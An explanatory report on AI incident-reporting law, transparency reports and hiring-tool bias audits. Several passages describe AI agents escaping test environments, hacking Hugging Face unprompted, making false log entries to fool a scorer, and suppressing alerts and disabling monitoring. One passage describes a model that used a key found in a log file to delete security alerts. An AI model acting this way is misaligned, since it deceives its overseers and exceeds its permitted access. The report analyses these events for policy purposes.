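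- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Gluck and Morrison Foerster. Gluck's table adds loss of property to the entry on loss of control, but the enacted California text does not include it.

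Deception is the only type of incident that developers must report under these laws before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
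| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time runs from | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

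All three states require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to be reported within 24 hours to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds on a Monday that a model has altered its monitoring records, and the company confirms on Friday of the following week that the model was deceiving it. If Monday's evidence supports a reasonable belief, the reports to New York and Illinois are due three days later, on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the deception, which would make the report due 26 days after the engineer found the altered records.

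The report is short. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to explain the cause of the incident or the company's response. In California, the developer may amend the report when it learns more.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

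The public will see very little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Starting on 1 January 2027, its emergency office must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If only one company reports an incident in a year, the office will struggle to describe it usefully without identifying the company. Illinois will publish a similar summary from 2029.

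### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's definition is much broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
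- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Commission's voluntary code of practice turns this into time limits for an initial report, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|
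| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies that sign the code also promise to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, so the AI Office should learn far more than an American state does. A provider that has not signed must still report incidents, but has to show in some other adequate way that it complies.

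Providers of high-risk systems will have to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. They will normally have 15 days, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules will apply to areas such as recruitment and credit from December 2027.

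If the retailer used its hiring tool in the EU after that date and found that the tool was unlawfully rejecting older applicants, it would probably have to report this within 15 days because it is the tool's provider. A business that had bought the tool would have to tell the provider first and then the authorities.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California's law and the EU's rules on models were in force in July 2026. New York's reporting duty had not yet started, and the governor of Illinois had signed the state's act only five days before the break-in began.

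At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Assuming the models were large enough to count as frontier models, the statute clearly supports Snow on three of the four kinds of incident.

**Access to model weights.** Even if the agents had taken a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, the incident would qualify only if it had led to death or bodily injury, and there are no reports of either.

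The agents' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk because they carried out a cyberattack that no human directed. The definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen code could count as property. But the harm would have to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the published accounts describe nothing on that scale.

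**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this too counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The deception category is the difficult one to apply because it requires no injury. METR found that agents had made false log entries and aimed to fool the automated scorer, while OpenAI saw no successful tampering with the logs its monitors use. A failed attempt might still qualify, since the statute covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring and does not expressly require success. It is less clear whether an automated scorer of test answers counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

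The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is alarming that hundreds of agents attacked another company without being told to, but the statute requires the deception itself to demonstrate the risk, and all the false entries METR saw were small tests. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it may be wrong. Snow gave it 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so the office may not have known about the false entries.

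If the attack qualified, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, the report was due by 4 August. Under New York's or Illinois's deadline, it would have been due by 23 July.

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report within five days. Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July. However, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI could argue that the Act's duties did not yet cover it. OpenAI could also dispute whether the harm was serious enough to require a report. In any case, the AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August.

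### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with a whole community. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53.

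The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. The state's emergency office had already said that the attack was not reportable under SB 53, and that act provides for fines but not for a court order to change how a company works. Bonta wants such an order, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

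The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. This could matter under SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, but in the introduction the allegation supports the claim that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

The state alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments but, for weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction describes some serious incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, but it does not define a loss of control, so it is hard to tell how serious most of the incidents were.

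Boone reports that Bonta also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This incident may fit SB 53's provision on deception better than the Hugging Face attack does, because it did not depend on a hacking test. But OpenAI had to report it only if the agents used deception and their conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public has no right to see any report OpenAI filed.

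The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office had announced the investigation about two months before the lawsuit.

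OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information, which contradicts the state's account. His claim that other companies face the same problem has some support, since METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

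The state has not yet proved its allegations. A ruling in its favour could give developers a reason to improve their monitoring even where SB 53 requires no report.

### Protection for employees who report

The authorities may first hear of an unreported incident from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act.

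Covered employees are protected only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Suppose a company dismisses a safety engineer after she tells the attorney general about a hidden incident. If she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and, if she wins, make the company pay her legal fees.

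Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must update an employee who raises a concern on the investigation every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

These protections cover few people. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature (although Gluck's table mentions them), so a tester hired through an agency is not covered. An engineer who works only on fairness is not covered either. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of the law to the authorities, but a biased model may not break any law that the engineer can identify.

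Illinois will have similar protections from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also protects contractors, former employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

### What the definitions miss, and the case for keeping them narrow

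Since the attack, the public has learned that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped control at companies that did not disclose it.

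SB 53 also does not cover most near misses. If the law had required OpenAI to report the security alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an official might have asked why the test was still running. But the official would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own staff underestimated. The confidential summaries that large developers send to California could reveal some near misses, but only if the developers have assessed the catastrophic risk those near misses pose.

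None of the three state laws treats discrimination as an incident, so a developer that discovers it in a model does not have to report it under those laws.

Supporters of narrow definitions have good arguments. An agency that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook an urgent one. A company that must report every fault it finds has a reason to look less hard. Detailed reports can also help attackers if they leak. The California legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A California State Assembly committee described an earlier version of the bill as a "light-touch" approach that relied on transparency. After the attack, the emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

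The argument about volume is weaker than it looks, because a state office could read 80 short reports from one developer and see whether the same weakness kept recurring. The risk of discouraging companies from testing is more serious, but it comes mostly from the fines and publicity that might follow a report. The United States addresses this risk in aviation by letting pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

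A state could do something similar for AI by keeping the 72-hour duty for grave incidents and requiring a confidential list of near misses every three months, with no fine for anything a company discloses in good faith. Developers might not oppose this. In August, OpenAI said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

Discrimination probably needs a separate reporting system. An emergency office has little expertise in judging hiring tools, and the harm usually appears as a pattern over months, with no single event to start a 72-hour deadline. Employment or consumer protection regulators would be better placed to receive those reports.

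## Publishing reports, and which companies do it

The public sees little of what companies tell the authorities about incidents, so it relies mostly on what companies publish. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce have published reports on their whole AI programmes, and the leading laboratories usually publish a card describing each major model. Very few companies give much detail about their training data, computing or users. IBM gave the most detail in 2025, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares what the main developers disclose.

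### Company reports, model cards and questionnaires

Microsoft published its third yearly *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in September 2026. Google has published a yearly account of its work on responsible AI since 2019, and Salesforce published its first in 2025. IBM has covered AI ethics in its general corporate impact reports. These reports are useful for finding out who is responsible for AI ethics at a company and how its rules have changed. In the 2026 edition, for example, Microsoft explains that it rewrote its internal standard to cover models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. They are less useful for judging a particular product, because the company chooses which products to describe.

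OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or model card for most of their major models. These cards can include detailed test results, and readers can compare successive cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has a section on the risks of using a model inside the company if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has a section with the same heading.

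Some companies publish reports on their models late or not at all. Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. A delay like Google's could now break California's law on transparency reports.

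A shared questionnaire makes companies easier to compare. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code, and it publishes their answers. Its subjects include risk assessment, security, governance, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content. The companies that pledged at the launch to take part included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese firms Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI were not among them. Companies answer mostly in prose, so two answers to the same question can contain nothing measurable to compare.

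Most businesses that use AI have never trained a model, so they have no reason to publish a model card. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative asks companies in all industries how they govern AI, using questions based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The retailer with the hiring tool could use such a survey to tell investors who oversees the tool and whether anyone has assessed its effect on applicants.

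### How the Transparency Index works

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the latest edition of the Index, the third since 2023. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does to prevent harm.

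For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to write a report addressing every indicator. That was 30 per cent, down from 74 per cent in 2024, according to the project's website. The researchers wrote reports on six other companies from public sources and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

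Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that declined to answer a standard set of questions about one of their models. Microsoft declined even though it publishes a long yearly report on its AI programme. One company that declined told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed in 89 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their entries, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

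A company can sometimes earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. If only its cloud provider knows how much energy the training took, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. A high total also does not mean that a model is safe or fair. IBM published a score of 0.85 for discrimination on a test of harmful output, where higher is better, and would have earned the same point for a score of 0.4.

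### The scores

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | The company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | The company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | The company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | The researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | The company |
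| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | The researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | The researchers |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | The researchers |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | The researchers |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask about a model's data and risks before they build a product on it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wan and colleagues put Amazon in the same group. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models the researchers examined, but their scores show that releasing weights does not guarantee openness about other matters.

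### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average fell by about 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues shorten to 40. About half of the fall, roughly 8.5 points, comes from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which average 21.5. Nearly 3 more points come from the loss of companies that scored well in 2024. The remaining 6 points come from the nine companies in both editions, whose average fell from about 55 to 49.

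Even those 6 points do not measure a change in openness alone, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new ones and rewrote, merged or split the other 36, making several of them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

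Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. A company can reveal facts that outsiders could never find, such as how it organises its staff. But the companies that did not write reports also seem more secretive in general. They averaged 3.5 points on six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log, against 4.6 for those that did.

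Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, the largest drop. The model examined in 2024 also had open weights, while the one examined in 2025 did not. The average score of the other eight companies fell by about 2 points.

There is still good evidence that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta lost 29 points on the Index, partly because it no longer published a list of the behaviour it tried to prevent in its models. But IBM and Writer became much more open, gaining 31 and 16 points. The Index also began to cover companies that had never disclosed much.

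Wan and colleagues expect future scores to rise because EU law requires training-data summaries. The 2025 edition is too early to test this, since the researchers chose the models in May 2025, before the EU's rules or California's law applied.

### What companies keep to themselves

Companies earned only 15 per cent of the available points for describing the size and make-up of their training data. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing, and 29 per cent for the model's impact, including who uses it and in which products, but 69 per cent for their acceptable-use policies. Companies have commercial reasons for this difference. Published terms of use can protect a company in court, while details of its training data can help copyright owners sue it.

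Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in training their models. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused an estimated 1,999 tonnes of carbon emissions based on the electricity grids it used, but none after counting its purchases of clean energy. Either figure could mislead if quoted without its method.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far the questions used to test a model's abilities overlapped with its training data. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from training on the test questions.

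Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. This objection is reasonable for some technical details but weak for data workers' pay.

IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources used to build its model, which shows that such disclosure is possible. IBM may have less to lose from it than a frontier laboratory does, though. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so rivals have less to gain from copying the model.

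### How to judge a report

A long report can contain very little that a reader could use. Four questions help to find out how much it contains:

1. Does it give both the number of cases and the total? Microsoft writes that staff reviewed more than 2,000 images from its generator MAI-Image-2 and found that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. The number could be 2 or 40, and 40 would be 2 per cent.
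2. Does it include failures? These might be tests the model did badly on, safeguards that testers got round, or products the company delayed. If there are none, the company has probably left them out.
3. Does it describe the test conditions? Readers need to know which version the company tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers had and who graded the results.
4. Does it show what has changed since the last report? The company should repeat the same measurements, and explain why if it drops one or counts differently.

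### Applying the questions to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex is a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI published its system card on 5 February 2026. The card answers the four questions fairly well, at least on cybersecurity.

OpenAI usually gives totals, but some of its percentages are easy to misread. It tested whether the model could carry out a complete attack in each of 15 simulated scenarios, and reported a pass rate of 80 per cent, or 12 scenarios. The model had 16 attempts at each scenario, and a single success counted as a pass. This is a sensible way to find out whether the model can complete an attack at all, but it does not show how reliably, because a scenario solved once counts the same as one solved 16 times.

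OpenAI also tested the software that monitors conversations for dangerous requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts from users, but only 37.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI does not state how many examples there were, so it is hard to know how precise these percentages are.

The card is most informative about failures. Testers found six "universal jailbreaks" in 1,375 hours of searching. Each was a single technique that got forbidden answers past the monitor on all six test requests. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, testers documented 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts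 at each. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its own testers had found. It promised to fix them but set no date.

OpenAI describes how the model got around one of its tests. In a simulated attack, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI removed the key, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

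The test conditions are mostly clear. OpenAI lists the tools the model had and explains that its simulated networks lack some of the defences a real company would have. It also acknowledges that the testers who attacked the monitor used it with earlier models, not with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI thinks this probably made little difference, but readers cannot verify this.

For comparison, OpenAI gives results for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the same 15 scenarios. It passed eight, or 53 per cent, although OpenAI repaired a flaw in one scenario before testing the new model. The card includes every individual result, so readers can also check OpenAI's commentary. In the text, OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved the flawed scenario before the repair, but according to the table, GPT-5.2-Codex solved it.

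The card covers the model's hacking skills in detail but has no section on fairness, privacy or energy use. This omission is easier to defend for a coding model than for a general chatbot, but an employer who used the model to build a program for sorting CVs would find nothing in the card about how the model treats applicants.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its published safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, claimed that it had not, and that OpenAI had therefore violated California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks. Much of the claim can be checked against two public documents.

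Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The framework then calls for safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The disputed promise is therefore more about OpenAI using the model itself than about selling it to customers.

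In the system card, OpenAI confirmed that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models in that category. It had no definitive proof that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project argued that the High classification required the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The company argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model with High cyber capability also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and explained its intended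 meaning in a note in the system card.

The wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation. The framework's table lists risks in one column and the required safeguards in the next, and the condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the risk column. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the documents were clear. OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, however, because the safeguards exist to deal with the risks in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls as depending on autonomy.

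If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI probably fell short. OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own requirements for a report on internal safeguards.

If OpenAI is right, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy. It had been more cautious about hacking, treating the model as dangerous because it could not rule that out. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

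The system card also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. This is a reason for caution, though it does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which would require the model to carry out a seriously harmful plan without direction. OpenAI could have clarified its framework before the release instead of in the accompanying card.

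It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court might accept that the framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Which promises outsiders can check

A numerical limit makes a company's promise easier to check, but the company can still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

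Google had made a vaguer promise to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities" or a material improvement in performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had done further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that people used it for a week before its card appeared. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm which model Google was running.

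A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it, according to Gallagher, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it removed that policy's commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

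Gallagher's article is a campaign group's account, and the companies would dispute parts of it. Still, the cases suggest that anyone checking a promise should find out which document is legally binding and which version applied on the day of the release, and save a copy in case the company later changes the text. They should also read the promise before the company's explanation of it, which in OpenAI's case came ten months later, with the model.

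## Auditing a hiring tool for bias in New York City

Unlike the laws on AI models, New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish how their hiring software treats people of different sexes and races. The city passed the law in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. There is more evidence on this audit duty than on any other for AI, and most of it is discouraging.

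### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple result, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. Software that only transcribes interviews or translates CVs does not count. The result must also carry enough weight in the decision, which means that the employer does one of the following:

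- relies on the result alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If the retailer hires in New York City, the law covers its screening tool, because no human reads an application that scores below the cut-off. The law also applies to early screening, so the tool is covered even though recruiters choose among the people who pass.

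The retailer could instead drop the cut-off and tell recruiters to base 40 per cent of their decision on the interview, 30 per cent on work history and 30 per cent on the score. The law would then no longer apply, although the software and any bias in it would be unchanged. The law would apply again if the retailer swapped the weights of the interview and the score.

According to JD Supra (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office and remote jobs that report to one. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so it would not cover software that searches the web for people to invite to apply.

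### Who arranges the audit, and what the public sees

The employer or employment agency must make sure the tool is audited, even if it bought the tool from a vendor. A vendor can arrange one audit for many customers. The auditor must be able to judge impartially and must not have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule does not forbid the employer or the vendor from paying for the audit.

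Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results, or a clearly labelled link to the summary, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for six months after it last uses the tool. It does not have to publish the auditor's full report.

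Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, though a notice on the website is enough. They must also explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but they do not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this requirement by describing a right to "opt out" of the tool.

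The New York City Administrative Code sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York normally sets the amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000, plus any penalties for missing notices.

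### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward, and then divides it by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the retailer:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
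| Women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.70 |

The women's ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. The tool would have had to select 64 women, eight more than it did, for the ratio to reach 0.80.

That number matters because of the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The federal employment regulator has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The retailer could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, but it would still have to obey other anti-discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

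Interpreting a ratio also requires knowing the number of applicants. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the retailer's would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. With 20 men and 20 women, a similar gap could easily arise by chance. The rule does not require auditors to report how likely a difference is to arise by chance.

### Tools that give scores

Some tools score applicants but leave the decision to the employer. For these, the auditor works out the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and uses that share in place of the selection rate.

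Suppose 110 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women score above the median. Their scoring rates are 55 and 45 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.82. But if recruiters interview only people who score above 80 out of 100, and 40 men and 20 women score that high, then 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are eligible for an interview. The women's impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.50, and the retailer does not have to publish it.

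The median's one advantage is that it gives the auditor a single measure for all employers that share a tool, even if they set different cut-offs. But the auditor learns little from it about the most selective employers.

### Combining sex and race

The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. DCWP gives a hypothetical example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit":

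| Comparison | Group with the lowest rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women (76 people) | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | White applicants (40 people) | 0.58 |
| Both combined | Asian women (12 people) | 0.33 |

The combined figures show that 25 per cent of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men. Someone who looked only at the comparison by sex would see little wrong. The judges in the General Motors case missed a pattern of this kind.

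Combining the categories also makes the groups smaller. The same example includes four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men and two of the women scored above the median, so a difference of one person produces ratios of 1.00 and 0.67.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must explain why, and the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. This avoids publishing ratios that mean little, but it can hide the worst result. In DCWP's other example, with about 2,600 applicants, the only ratio below 0.80 is for the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, and the auditor could leave it out.

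### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites, because DCWP does not appear to keep a public collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team saved a proper copy.

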